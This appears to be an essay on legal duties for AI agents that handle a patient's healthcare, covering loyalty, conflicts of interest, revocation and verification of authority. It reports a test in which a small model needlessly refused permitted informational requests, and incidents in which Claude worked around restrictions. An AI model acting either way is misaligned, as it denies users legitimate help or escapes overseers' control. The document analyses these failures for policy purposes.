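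Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority given. Because instructions are never complete, an agent must interpret them reasonably and sometimes ask. If Ana says "get me in as soon as possible", the AI agent should check whether she would want a clinic sixty miles away.

Disclosure means making a reasonable effort to inform the principal of facts that she would want to know or that matter to the agent's work, including the agent's own breaches. If the AI agent missed the deadline for an insurance appeal, the operator should tell Ana, even if she would never have noticed. Kolt points out that what an AI system "knows" is still an open scientific question. Placing the duty on the operator avoids much of that difficulty, because its logs can show what the software received and did.

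Confidentiality limits how the operator may use information it has good reason to hold. It may read Ana's potassium result to answer her question, but not to decide which advertisements she sees. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes barring companies from harming users by sharing, selling or exploiting what they tell a conversational agent. Companies would need the user's explicit permission to disclose this information to others, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation.

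### What operators have agreed to

An operator could promise loyalty and care in its terms of service. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on April 19, 2026. None of the four companies expressly accepted duties of loyalty, care or the like, but none expressly denied being the user's agent. They disclaimed warranties, capped their liability and made users responsible for relying on the output. The same was true for paying subscribers. OpenAI's agreement with business customers goes further and states that the company and the customer are independent contractors, not agents.

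Since then, OpenAI has stated the user's responsibilities but not its own. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, dates a new section on Dots to September 30. The November 13 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for what dots do and share on their behalf, and requires them to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The company's general consumer terms still date from January, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026) records the same text on October 5 and October 21. Google changed its terms on July 31 so that its warning about professional advice explicitly excludes medical diagnosis and treatment, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

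Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) made users responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes for them, and told users to confirm the accuracy of those actions independently. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* make business customers "solely responsible" for supervising their AI agents. A business can assign an employee to do that, but Ana has only herself, and she cannot supervise anything on the Monday when delirium sets in. Surrogate law assumes that the patient cannot supervise whoever is acting for her, so it places the duties on them.

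These terms do not necessarily rule out a duty of loyalty. A principal is often responsible to outsiders for what her agent does, yet the agent still owes her loyalty. OpenAI holds Ana responsible for her dot's bookings, and it could also promise her that fees will not influence them, but so far it has not.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about them, which fits poorly with how families will use these products. Read literally, this clause would bar Inés from basing her decision about the defibrillator on ChatGPT's analysis of her mother's records, an analysis a worried daughter would probably ask for.

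### Conflicts of interest

The Uniform Law Commission's Act addresses one kind of conflict of interest by barring a nursing home's owners, operators, employees and contractors from acting as health-care agent or default surrogate for a resident who lacks capacity. The bar does not apply to those who are the resident's family members, live-in partner or descendants of that partner. States may extend the bar to other residential care facilities. Nursing-home staff also cannot witness a resident's power of attorney.

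The drafters worry that residents come to depend on the home for nearly everything, so they think the person deciding for residents should be independent of it. They explain that the home's workers are not "inherently suspicious" and may care deeply about residents. The bar applies without proof that a particular nurse would abuse the power, and section 8 of the Act gives residents no way to waive it.

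The Act does not list hospitals, insurers or drug companies, but its reasoning applies to an AI agent whenever the patient depends on the agent's supplier and the supplier gains from her decisions. A daughter who works at the home has a reason to care about her mother apart from her job. A company's product has no such tie to the patient, so the family exception has no parallel for software.

The great advantage of prohibition is that it works even if nobody can detect the bias. But it would also rule out some useful AI agents. A free agent funded by booking fees may be the only one that some patients can afford, and a hospital's own software probably has the best information about the hospital's calendar.

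Disclosure burdens the operator less and leaves the choice to the patient. Erickson suggests disclosing a conflict if a reasonable person would consider the AI agent compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. A platform that receives money from payday lenders, for example, would have to disclose this when a user asks about business loans. If a conflict is serious enough, the company should eliminate it or the software should decline to answer. But Ana cannot tell from a notice such as "we may earn a fee" whether the fee changed the order of the doctors on her list. She would also need to know which doctors the list left out.

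The third option, separation of functions, keeps the people and software that earn the money apart from those that advise the patient. For example, the program that ranks cardiologists would never receive data about fees. Patients cannot see whether a company has done this, so someone would have to test it, for instance by sending the same thousand requests with the fees switched on and then off and comparing the rankings.

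Kolt mentions a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, which would give operators a reason to run such tests. Under this rule, an AI agent would be presumed not to be acting in the user's interests until there is an explanation of how its actions promote them.

The table proposes a rule for each kind of supplier. No statute sets these rules.

| Supplier of Ana's AI agent | How its interests may differ from hers | Suggested rule |
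|---|---|---|
| Nursing home where she lives | It gains if she stays and does not complain | Prohibit it from acting for her, though it may run the home's own calendar |
| Hospital | It loses revenue if she goes elsewhere | Allow bookings within the hospital, with a clear label; prohibit choosing a specialist for her |
| Insurer | It saves money if she drops a claim | Allow it to look up her coverage; prohibit it from handling her appeals |
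| Company that sells advertising to drug makers | It gains if she asks for an advertised drug | Prohibit any payment from affecting answers about treatment; separate the advertising business |
| Booking service that clinicians pay | It earns money when she sees a new doctor | Disclose the fee beside each name, and rank doctors without fee data |

The case for prohibition is clearest when the agent's operator is the patient's insurer. When Ana appeals a refusal to pay for a drug, the insurer is the other side, and the *Restatement* bars an agent from supporting an adverse party. Even with full disclosure, it would not make sense for the insurer's software to write that appeal. The same conflict does not arise when the software checks how much of her deductible remains, because she and the insurer both want the right number.

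OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* show that it sells advertising. Its promise not to target ads with connected medical records protects confidentiality. Loyalty would also require that no advertiser's payment affect what ChatGPT tells Ana about her drugs, because an advertiser could profit from a slanted answer without ever seeing her records.

Booking fees are the most likely conflict of interest. Suppose Ana's own cardiologist has an opening in nine days, and a doctor she has never met has one tomorrow through Zocdoc. The operator may earn money only from the second booking. The earlier appointment may be better for her, but the AI agent should show her both openings and tell her which one earns the operator money. Banning these fees outright seems excessive, since Ana can compare the two options and change her mind before the visit.

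### Where a duty of loyalty could come from

Kolt would build the duties of human agents into both the design of AI agents and the rules that govern them. A general duty of loyalty is attractive because it covers situations nobody foresaw, so Ana does not have to write "and don't favor doctors who pay you" into every request. But it is hard to turn that duty into something software can follow, and Kolt concedes that, on some level, doing so is the whole problem of making AI do what people want. Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that programming AI to care about its own resources, so that rewards and penalties would work on it, would create the conflicts that agency law is meant to prevent.

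Erickson places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the software, which avoids the objection that nobody can hold a tool to a fiduciary standard. Erickson argues that the duty arises because conversational products come across as attentive, knowledgeable advisers. That reasoning fits a chatbot that discusses Ana's statin in a warm voice better than it fits a silent program that can cancel her cardiology visits. For AI agents, the power to act on a patient's accounts seems a better trigger for the duty, though a rule based only on that power would miss software that influences treatment just by talking.

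Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had earlier proposed a similar duty for online companies that collect personal information and invite people's trust. He argued that these companies are "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that are narrower than a doctor's. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. They also doubted the comparison with doctors, who do not make most of their money by helping other businesses market to their patients. And they feared that the idea would distract legislators from structural remedies, such as competition law.

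An operator's obligations to shareholders do not necessarily prevent it from owing loyalty to patients. Investor-owned hospitals employ doctors who owe duties to patients, and a company must obey the law while it pursues profit. The objection about business models is harder to answer. If an AI agent's revenue comes from clinicians or advertisers, a duty of loyalty conflicts with how the company makes money, and courts may interpret the duty weakly so that the product remains viable. A subscription reduces the conflict, but only if the operator does not also collect fees from clinicians or advertisers.

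Greenwood proposes that operators commit to loyalty by contract, without waiting for courts or legislators. Under "Observable Contractual Loyalty", the operator promises specific behavior that outsiders can check, such as not letting undisclosed commissions influence recommendations. A second document records the user's limits, like a spending cap and a list of approved vendors. Greenwood's precedent is the companies that sell software to law firms, which often agree to act as a firm's confidential agent in a limited role. They do so because a 1961 case, *United States v. Kovel*, extended the confidentiality of lawyers' communications with clients to some outsiders who help the lawyer as agents.

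Patients lack the bargaining power that lawyers had in that example. Lawyers could refuse to buy software that put their clients' secrets at risk, so vendors accepted the duties. Hospitals have similar power, and OpenAI has a healthcare addendum for hospitals that send it protected records. Ana can only click "agree" or go without the agent. A list of promises also leaves gaps, and a company's lawyers will find them before she does.

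The two approaches would work best together. Legislation would impose a general duty of loyalty on anyone who operates an AI agent for patients, and operators' published promises would let others check whether they meet it. A purely voluntary scheme would mostly attract companies that already intend to behave well, but it could start sooner and would give legislators something concrete to copy.

### A first test of loyalty

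Greenwood tested whether gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, would keep such promises. Its instructions described its duties and the user's limits, including a $200 cap on each purchase. The model then answered 40 consumer requests, and a larger model, gpt-4o, compared each answer with the behavior Greenwood had specified. In the April 2026 run, 33 answers (82.5 percent) passed.

Greenwood classes all seven failures as needless refusals. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also declined to recommend a restaurant, because it could deal only with approved vendors. The limits applied to purchases, but the user had asked for information. An AI agent would make the same mistake in medicine if it could book Ana's visits but refused to tell her when the next one was. One of the seven refusals is debatable,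 because the model would not produce a credit report on a man called John Doe, and many people would call that good judgment.

The test provides little evidence about conflicts of interest. Only two of the 40 requests contained a conflict that the automated check could assess, and the model passed both. An earlier version of the check also passed an answer about project-management software because it found no mention of compensation, although the scenario involved a referral commission. Greenwood corrected this, and the check now reports "not applicable". The perfect score for asking users to confirm transactions also overstates the model's performance, because it counts answers in which the model refused to do anything.

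Models in late 2026 are far more capable, so the pass rate and the habit of refusing may not carry over to Ana's AI agent. In the incidents Anthropic reported in October, Claude showed the opposite fault, working around restrictions when it should have stopped. Greenwood recommends expanding the test to about 500 scenarios, including some from health care. The most useful additions would be cases where the operator earns more from the worse option, such as Ana's choice between two cardiologists.

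### When the duties collide

Suppose Ana, who has capacity, tells her AI agent to cancel her cardiology visits and stop requesting her heart drugs because she is tired of being a patient. Obeying her seems to conflict with caring for her.

A capable patient may refuse treatment, so the instruction is lawful and the AI agent should follow it. Out of care, it should also tell her once, plainly, that stopping some heart drugs suddenly can be dangerous, and offer to message her cardiologist. It should not keep raising the subject, or quietly leave one appointment in place for her own good. Erickson would consider how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. On that approach, an AI agent could answer questions about vaping, with a warning, but would refuse to give advice on self-harm.

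The agent does not have to obey, however, if the patient tells it to say she has lost her tablets so that the pharmacy will give her a double supply. Agents must obey only lawful instructions, and this one would require the agent to lie to obtain medication.

Suppose Ana asks the AI agent to fill in a form before surgery and leave out how much she drinks. The AI agent owes her confidentiality, so it should not volunteer this information to the clinic. But Kolt notes that an agent must deal honestly with third parties as well as with the principal, and Anthropic forbids using its services to deceive anyone. The AI agent can therefore leave the question blank but cannot answer "none". It should also explain to Ana that the anesthetist asks because heavy drinking can make surgery riskier, which may change her mind.

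Half-truths are a harder case. If Ana wants her antidepressant left off the medication list for her surgeon, every line will be true, but the surgeon will assume the list is complete. The AI agent could label the list "partial", although that would reveal that she is hiding something. She may then prefer to fill in the form herself, and she is free to do so. But the operator's software should not send a clinician a misleading list that looks as if it came straight from her records.

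The answer changes if Inés gives the instruction. As Ana's surrogate, she might ask the AI agent not to mention that her mother fell at home, because she fears the hospital will recommend a nursing home. The AI agent still works for Ana, who needs the doctors to know about the fall. Inés may believe she is protecting her mother's wish to live at home. She can argue for that wish openly, but keeping the fall from the doctors could leave a bleed or a broken hip untreated.

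When appointments are scarce, Ana's interests conflict with those of people who are not the operator's customers. Her AI agent can check for cancellations every minute and take an opening before anyone who books by phone hears of it. It could also hold several openings while she decides. Suppose a clinic has 20 openings and 30 patients who need one. If each AI agent holds three, seven patients can tie up all 20. Greenwood's test would miss this problem because it examines one decision at a time, and Greenwood acknowledges that it cannot show whether individually loyal decisions together cause harm.

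Loyalty does not require the AI agent to use every advantage. It may check for openings often, as a devoted daughter would, but it must not exaggerate Ana's symptoms to make her case seem urgent. Holding spare appointments is lawful unless the clinic forbids it, and operators have little reason to stop while their competitors continue. The clinic or booking platform should therefore set the limit, for example one held appointment per patient for each kind of visit.

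The operator also has a conflict of its own, because it cannot put every user first if 400 of them want the same opening. It would do better to take requests in the order they arrive and leave triage to the clinic's staff. If it ranked users by medical need, it would be performing triage itself, using records they shared so that it could help them individually. The clinic should keep some openings for patients who telephone, because no AI agent is acting for them.

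## How a patient takes authority back

A patient who no longer trusts the person acting for her can end the arrangement without proving disloyalty. Under section 15 of the Uniform Law Commission's Act, she can dismiss a health-care agent, cancel her choice of a default surrogate or withdraw an instruction about her care, in whole or in part. Any act that clearly shows her intention is enough, including a remark to a clinician. Ana needed a signed document and a witness to appoint Inés, but she can undo the appointment by telling a nurse, "I don't want my daughter deciding for me any more." She could also keep Inés as her agent for everything except decisions about heart devices. A new directive revokes an older one only where the two conflict.

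Ana loses the power to revoke if a court finds that she lacks the capacity to do so. A clinician's finding has the same effect, but a second professional must confirm it if she objects. Revoking can take less understanding than choosing a treatment. The drafters describe a patient who cannot follow a complex medical decision but knows that she has fallen out with the sister she appointed.

A default surrogate is easier to remove. A patient without capacity can disqualify one by words or gesture, as long as she clearly communicates that she does not want that person deciding for her. According to the comment, patients without capacity may feel strongly uncomfortable with someone, and the law should respect this whatever their disability. The stricter rule for Inés makes sense because Ana chose her while well, whereas a statute chose the default surrogate. One confused evening should not undo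 Ana's choice. The drawback of the looser rule is that a delirious patient may reject a devoted husband in favor of a relative who knows her less well.

Ana also chose her AI agent, but the looser rule suits it better. If she tells the agent to stop, it should stop, however confused she seems. Without Inés, Ana might have nobody to speak for her in the hospital, whereas without the agent some errands would wait until someone else did them.

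Unless the directive provides otherwise, a spouse's appointment as health-care agent ends automatically when either partner files for divorce, when they agree in writing to a legal separation, or when the spouse has abandoned the patient for more than a year. If the court dismisses the divorce petition or the partner withdraws it, the filing no longer counts.

English law makes it harder to take authority back. Under the Mental Capacity Act, Ana could revoke a lasting power of attorney only while she had the capacity to do so, and in practice she would sign a deed and notify the Office of the Public Guardian. Divorce ends a spouse's power only once it is final, so an estranged husband could still be making decisions for her months after the petition. England has no ranked list of default surrogates from which a patient could disqualify a relative, and her objection to one is among the feelings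 that the decision-maker must consider.

### Who has to hear about it

Revocation protects Ana only if the people treating her know about it. If she dismisses Inés over breakfast, the American Act requires Inés to tell a responsible clinician as soon as reasonably feasible. The clinician must record the revocation and, if it is in writing, ask for a copy.

The first step is the weakest because it depends on the person who has just lost the power, who may be hurt or think Ana is making a mistake. These duties also cover only the clinician's own records. They don't require the hospital to warn a clinic across town, so Ana would do well to tell her doctors herself.

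She might instead tell her AI agent that she no longer wants Inés to decide for her. Typing that message could count as an act that clearly shows her intention. But the Act doesn't require the operator to pass it on, so her doctors might never learn of it. If Inés were only a default surrogate, the message might not be valid. A patient must disqualify a default surrogate either in a signed record or by telling an "individual". Software is not an individual, and a chat message may not count as signed. The AI agent should explain this to Ana and offer her a short statement to send to her doctor.

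### Patients who bind their future selves

Some patients fear that they will revoke a directive too easily. The Act offers states an optional provision, known as a Ulysses clause, that lets a patient make all or part of her mental-health directive irrevocable during a psychiatric or psychological event she specifies. The event can be as broad as "an acute mental health crisis" or as narrow as one symptom combined with refusal of one drug.

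A Ulysses clause needs a separate document and two witnesses in the same place as the patient, whereas an ordinary power of attorney needs only one witness, who may attend by video or sometimes by telephone. The two witnesses must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the patient understood the risks and benefits and acted freely. The clause keeps the directive valid during the crisis, and according to the comment, clinicians can then implement it if they find that she lacks capacity.

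A woman with bipolar disorder might have had four manic episodes, each time refusing the drug that had ended the previous one and later wishing her doctors had given it to her. She would know more about her next episode than any surrogate. If she writes a directive consenting to the drug but can revoke it while manic, it fails in the situation she wrote it for.

On the other hand, she may have a new reason to refuse, such as a tremor the drug has since caused, and her doctors may mistake that reason for a symptom. A family tired of these crises could also pressure her into signing. The witnesses can guard against pressure when she signs, but they cannot judge a year later whether the event she described has occurred. A clause seems easiest to defend when it names a narrow event and a treatment she has already had, and when she renews it every year or two.

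She might reasonably want to bind herself in the same way to an AI agent that ignored "cancel everything" during a manic episode, because she once cancelled her psychiatrist and her lithium refills in a single night. But with such an agent, software would decide whether she was ill enough to be overruled. The operator might replace the model between her signature and the crisis, and would also profit from a product that customers could not switch off.

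Nobody should be able to make an AI agent's authority irrevocable, and a patient can get most of the protection irrevocability would offer without it. The appointments and prescriptions the agent has already arranged could stay in place after she switches it off. The agent could also require a day's delay before any mass cancellation and alert a person she had named. Any binding instruction about treatment should go in a directive that human clinicians apply.

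### Why outsiders may rely on power that has ended

Suppose a clinic has accepted bookings from Ana's AI agent for a year. On Sunday she withdraws the agent's permission. On Monday, because of a software fault, it books a $200 visit anyway, and the clinic keeps an hour free for her. The agent no longer had authority to book, but Ana may still owe the $200.

The reason is apparent authority, which outsiders may rely on because the principal made it look real. Ana let the clinic deal with the AI agent for a year and never told the clinic that anything had changed. Under American agency law, apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If the AI agent is legally only Ana's tool, a court might reach the same result by treating the booking as her own act. She could try to recover the $200 from the operator, but the operator's terms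 probably cap what it would pay.

The rule puts the loss on Ana because she could have prevented it with one message, while the clinic had no reason to ask. That is fair when the principal knows whom her agent deals with. But Ana may not know which clinics, pharmacies and platforms her AI agent has contacted. The operator has a record of them and can notify them all within seconds, so it should bear the loss if it fails to.

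Similarly, the Act lets anyone assume without inquiry that a directive is genuine and still in effect, unless they have good cause to believe that it is invalid or that the patient has revoked it. English law also protects people who deal with an attorney without knowing that the power has ended. Without such rules, a doctor might hesitate to follow any directive in an emergency. But while a court can order someone to repay $200, it cannot reverse an operation that a dismissed surrogate approved.

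### What revoking a token leaves behind

In software, the closest equivalent to revocation is cancelling the access token that lets the AI agent into an account. Most access tokens expire quickly, but many apps also get a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. *§170.315(g)(10) Standardized API for patient and population services*, a certification rule from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), requires servers to make refresh tokens valid for at least three months for apps that can store credentials securely. Each renewal starts a new period, so an app in regular use may keep its access indefinitely unless the patient cancels it.

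The same rule requires the server to cut off an app within one hour of a patient's request. This requirement has applied to all software certified under the rule since March 11, 2024, according to ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024). The server can also meet the requirement by letting a short-lived token expire within that hour.

The one-hour rule is still in force, and this year's deregulation of health software appears to leave it unchanged. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed 34 certification criteria for removal, including those for tamper-resistant logs, but not the one containing the one-hour rule. The final rule cuts only 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The other 39 stay intact, and the foundational privacy and security requirements remain, according to Pennic (2026)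 in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), does not list the one-hour criterion among its changes, which start to take effect in late December.

The rule applies only to certified medical-record software, and certification is voluntary, so a booking platform may have no such deadline. An hour's delay is tolerable for an app that only reads lab results, but it is a long time for software that can act in seconds, and ONC now wants these connections to "move beyond read-only interactions". Once an AI agent can change things through the portal, the portal should cut off its access within seconds.

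HIPAA has a separate procedure for revoking a signed authorization that lets a hospital release records. *§ 164.508(b)(5)*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, lets the patient revoke at any time, but only in writing. She cannot undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on the authorization, and some authorizations that insurers require are also excepted. A policy at UT Health San Antonio (2003) accordingly disclaims liability for anything the institution released in good faith before the revocation. The revocation takes effect only when the hospital receives it, so telling the operator is not enough. Ana can therefore dismiss her daughter orally, but she has to write to the hospital to stop a release of her records.

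None of this removes the copies the operator already holds. Ana has to ask for deletion separately, and her rights depend on the operator's promises and on state law. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, gives consumers a right to deletion that also covers companies the operator shared the data with. The operator's software may also have stored "has heart failure" as a memory from a conversation, and deleting the imported records would not necessarily delete that memory. She should get a copy of the activity log before anything is deleted, because it may be her only evidence in a later dispute.

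Powers that the AI agent has passed on are harder to trace. If Ana's AI agent gave a delivery company's AI agent a separate token, cancelling her agent's token may leave the other one working. Ibrahim and Li note that ordinary tokens handle such chains by nesting one inside another. Their system checks authority again at each request, so it should refuse anything that depends on Ana's link to her AI agent once that link is gone. They also want each AI agent to have its own identity instead of impersonating its user. Ana could then shut out the AI agent without changing her password or locking herself out.

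### "Stop handling my care" at 9 p.m.

One evening Ana, who has capacity, types "stop handling my care" to her AI agent. Three tasks are unfinished. The pharmacy has received a refill request for her heart drug but has not filled it, and she has four days of tablets left. The agent is holding an appointment slot with her cardiologist but has not confirmed it. Her hospital has sent 140 of 200 pages of her record to a clinic for a second opinion.

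A patient who tells her AI agent to stop might mean forever, or only that she has had enough messages for one night. The agent should assume the broader meaning and work out the details later, because she can easily switch it back on.

- 9:00 p.m. The operator's system blocks new requests, so that the stop does not depend on the language model obeying it. The only exception is an instruction to halt the records transfer.
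- 9:01 p.m. The AI agent sends Ana one message that lists the three tasks, what will happen to each if she does nothing, and whom to contact.
- 9:02 p.m. The operator destroys its own tokens, asks the portal, pharmacy and booking platform to cancel them, and notifies any other AI agents working on her errands.
- 10:02 p.m. If the portal received the request at 9:02 and accepts it as Ana's direction, its hour is up. Ana can check its list of connected apps.
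- The next morning. The operator sends her the activity log, and asks whether to delete her records and the memories drawn from them.

The refill request should stay with the pharmacy. Withdrawing it would be a new act, and it could leave the patient without a heart drug by the weekend. If she does not want the tablets, she can decline to collect them. If the request had still been a draft, the AI agent should have left it unsent and told her how many tablets she had left.

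Ana has just withdrawn the permission the AI agent would need to confirm the cardiology visit, so the agent should not confirm it, even though doing so takes one click and she probably wants the visit. The agent's message should tell her when the opening expires and include a link to book it herself. Visits confirmed before nine o'clock stay in her calendar.

Stopping the transfer matters most, because Ana cannot take back a disclosure. The clinic will probably keep the 140 pages, and someone should tell the clinic that the records are incomplete, since a missing medication list could mislead a doctor. If the hospital is acting on a signed authorization, Ana also needs to send the hospital a written revocation, which the AI agent can draft in its message.

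Older requests may be pending too. A hospital currently has 30 days to answer a patient's request for her records, so a request from three weeks ago could still produce a disclosure. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new federal rule will shorten the deadline to 15 days, with one possible extension. Hospitals must comply from July 2027. The operator's list should therefore include every unanswered request.

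The 9:01 message should contain only facts about the three tasks, because it could easily turn into a sales pitch, with a warning that patients who leave miss more doses. If Ana does not reply, the AI agent should not write again that night.

### Endings that Ana does not have to request

Ana may never tell the agent to stop, perhaps because she has died or forgotten that the permissions exist. No statute sets rules for when an AI agent's authority should then end, but agency law and surrogate law suggest some.

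The patient's death should end all of the AI agent's authority. Death also ends an ordinary agent's authority, although under the *Restatement (Third)* only once the agent has notice of it. An unconfirmed report of death should only pause the AI agent, because ending its authority over a mistaken report could stop a living patient's refills. Once the death is confirmed, the operator should leave the records and any remaining appointments to whoever handles the estate.

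If Ana is silent for a long time, she may be in the hospital or simply content. Under the Act, a spouse's absence counts as abandonment only after more than a year, which is far too long for software that orders drugs every month. After perhaps 60 days without hearing from Ana, the AI agent should ask her whether to continue. If she does not answer, it should pause and alert the person she has named, so that her heart drug does not run out unnoticed.

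If another company buys the operator, the AI agent's authority should stop until Ana agrees to the new owner. She chose a particular company, and the buyer might be her insurer. The new owner should not get her records merely because she didn't open an email about the sale. The divorce rule is a useful model because it presumes that a patient would not want the appointment to survive a change in the relationship, but lets her say otherwise in advance.

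An operator that learns of a serious security flaw should pause the AI agent at once. The Act disqualifies a would-be surrogate if a court finds that the person endangers the patient, even without a restraining order. The operator should not wait for a court, because the operator will usually learn of the flaw first.

Major model updates are the hardest case because operators release them too often for a patient to renew every permission each time, yet a new model may interpret "find me a good cardiologist" differently. Permissions for fixed tasks, such as requesting one named drug until June 30, can continue because their limits are set outside the model. But permissions that rely on the model's judgment should pause until the operator has tested both versions on a sample of Ana's past errands, without carrying them out. If the new version would have chosen different doctors or sent more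 of her record, Ana should see those differences before she lets it continue.

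## How hospitals and platforms check authority, and who answers for errors

Even if Ana sets her AI agent's permissions carefully, a receptionist who gets a request in her name can't see them. Hospitals have long had the same problem with relatives who speak for patients. Surrogate law deals with it through light checks and by protecting clinicians who make honest mistakes.

### How clinicians check a human surrogate

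Under the Uniform Law Commission's Act, clinicians may normally presume that Inés's power of attorney is valid, so they mainly need to confirm that the woman at the bedside is Inés. A default surrogate usually has no document. The clinician may ask him to declare, under penalty of perjury, the facts that give him authority, such as that he is the patient's brother and that nobody ranked above him is available. Anyone who refuses to provide this declaration in good time loses the right to act. But the clinician does not have to ask for it and, according to the drafters' comment, has no duty to investigate the claim.

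The patient can be a better check than any form, because clinicians must, if possible, tell her who is deciding for her before they act. If a man has falsely sworn that he is her brother, for example, she may be able to tell them that she has no brother.

Clinicians must normally follow a surrogate's decision, but they may refuse if the care is unavailable, falls below accepted standards, or would break a law or court order. They may also refuse if the care conflicts with a conscience policy that the hospital announced in time, or with their own convictions where other law allows that objection. Whoever refuses must tell the patient and the surrogate, try to arrange a transfer, and keep providing life-sustaining and comfort care in the meantime. For some refusals, the duty to keep providing care can end after ten days if no transfer is possible.

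The Act protects doctors who make good-faith mistakes about who has authority. A doctor who reasonably believes that a man is the patient's son is not liable for following his decision, even if he turns out to be a nephew with no authority. Nor is a doctor liable for turning away the real son because of a reasonable belief that he was an impostor. If the law protected only compliance, the safest course for a doctor would be to obey anyone who claimed authority. The protection does not excuse bad treatment. A clinician or hospital that intentionally violates its duties under the Act can owe a patient who gave a health-care instruction $50,000 or her actual loss, whichever is greater, though states may change the figure. The drafters set a minimum because the provable loss is often too small to deter violations.

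*Locating and Identifying Third-Party Decision-Makers* (2022) compares state statutes and concludes that clinicians make many decisions about who can act for a patient ad hoc, sometimes with a hospital lawyer's help and sometimes probably without much thought. Alaska lets clinicians demand a sworn statement, while Arizona's statute does not specify how to confirm a surrogate's identity. The article does not measure what clinicians do and calls for research on the question.

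It proposes that the amount of checking should depend on the stakes, the time available and whether anything looks odd. If a patient says "This is my wife", nobody needs to see a marriage license. In one of its composite cases, a man with dementia has had a foot amputated, and the adult son who lives with him demands to take him home against medical advice. The patient says he does not know who any of them are. There is a remote chance that the "son" is a squatter who would lose his home if the patient moved to a nursing home. Because nothing is urgent, the hospital can ask for identification. An identity card would prove the man's name but not his good intentions.

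### What an AI agent would have to prove

A nurse who recognizes Inés and has read the power of attorney knows who Inés is, whom she represents and what she may do. When software acts for the patient, a clinic needs separate proof of each fact.

| What the clinic needs to know | Possible proof | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who the patient is | Ana signs in to her portal herself | Someone else may have her password |
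| Which AI agent is asking | Its operator registers it and receives a cryptographic key, which signs every request | The key is no evidence that Ana agreed to anything |
| What the AI agent may do | Ana approves a list of permitted acts with an end date | She may have changed her mind or lost capacity since |

Zocdoc combines registration with a rule that the AI agent must obtain the patient's consent, as Hughes reported. Registration lets a platform block a badly behaved operator in one step. With registration alone, however, the platform must rely on the operator's claim that each patient agreed.

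A signed delegation would close that gap. Ana signs in at the hospital and approves a short statement, such as "this AI agent, run by this company, may move my visits until June 30". The hospital's server adds a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the text. The AI agent attaches the signed statement to each request, and the clinic's system can confirm in a fraction of a second that the hospital issued it.

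*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such delegations on two existing standards: OAuth 2.0, which issues access tokens, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who signed in. Under the proposal, AI agents would identify themselves and the people they act for, but where a person could browse anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorized it. Ana's AI agent could look through a clinic's open appointments without naming her, and give her name when it books.

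The clinic can check an AI agent's authority more carefully when more is at stake, as it would with a relative. A valid delegation is enough to reschedule a check-up. Before cancelling a heart-failure patient's cardiology visit, the clinic should ask her, just as it would tell her about a surrogate's decision before acting on it. A text message may not work, because an agent that reads and answers her messages could approve its own request. The clinic should ask through a channel the agent cannot operate, such as a prompt in the hospital's app that opens only with her fingerprint.

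### Whether hospitals should admit patients' AI agents

Zocdoc allows registered AI agents. Bruce reports that Nabile Safdar of Emory Healthcare sees health systems as choosing instead between blocking patients' agents and building their own. But a hospital's own AI agent is a poor replacement for Ana's because it works for the hospital.

The Act's drafters considered a similar problem when deciding how default surrogates should be chosen. A minority of states leave much of that choice to the doctor. The drafters preferred a fixed order, partly because a surrogate is supposed to be a check on doctors, who might pick someone who agrees with them. A hospital that admits only its own AI agent likewise chooses who represents the patient.

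Pattison and colleagues, including Noam Kolt, make the most direct argument for giving AI agents access to services. They reason that if Ana is entitled to use a service, someone she authorizes to use it for her is exercising her entitlement and does not need a separate one. They draw on the bioethics of surrogate decision-making, where blocking a surrogate blocks the patient's own exercise of authority. They conclude there should be a strong presumption against blocking an AI agent that acts within the limits its user has set.

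The comparison with surrogates is weaker than it looks. If a hospital turns Inés away when Ana is delirious, nobody can speak for Ana. If it turns away Ana's AI agent when she is well, she loses time, which matters, but she keeps her authority and can still call the hospital herself. The argument is much stronger for a patient with a speech impairment or severe arthritis, who may find both the phone and the portal hard to use. Pattison and colleagues also compare AI agents to screen readers, which is a close comparison for these patients.

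They accept that a platform may restrict AI agents to prevent a concrete harm, provided the restriction works, no milder one would do, and it does at least as much good as harm. Hospitals have at least three worries that could justify such a restriction.

An attacker who hijacks an AI agent could steal records or cancel operations. But banning AI agents mainly stops those that identify themselves, since a hospital can't easily tell an agent that signs in with a patient's password from the patient. Pattison and colleagues describe an AI agent called TomWikiAssist that began editing Wikipedia in March 2026. When volunteers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. The ban may well have been right, but banning agents that identify themselves gives operators a reason to disguise them. Hospitals would probably learn more about agent traffic by registering agents than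 by banning them. A small clinic without security staff could still reasonably refuse AI agents until its software supplier offers access tokens for them.

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an AI agent answering one query may produce 20 times the traffic of a human user. But most AI traffic comes from other sources. By one estimate, programs collecting training data generated up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. A hospital can limit the load from agents by capping the number of requests per patient per hour, which burdens patients less than a ban.

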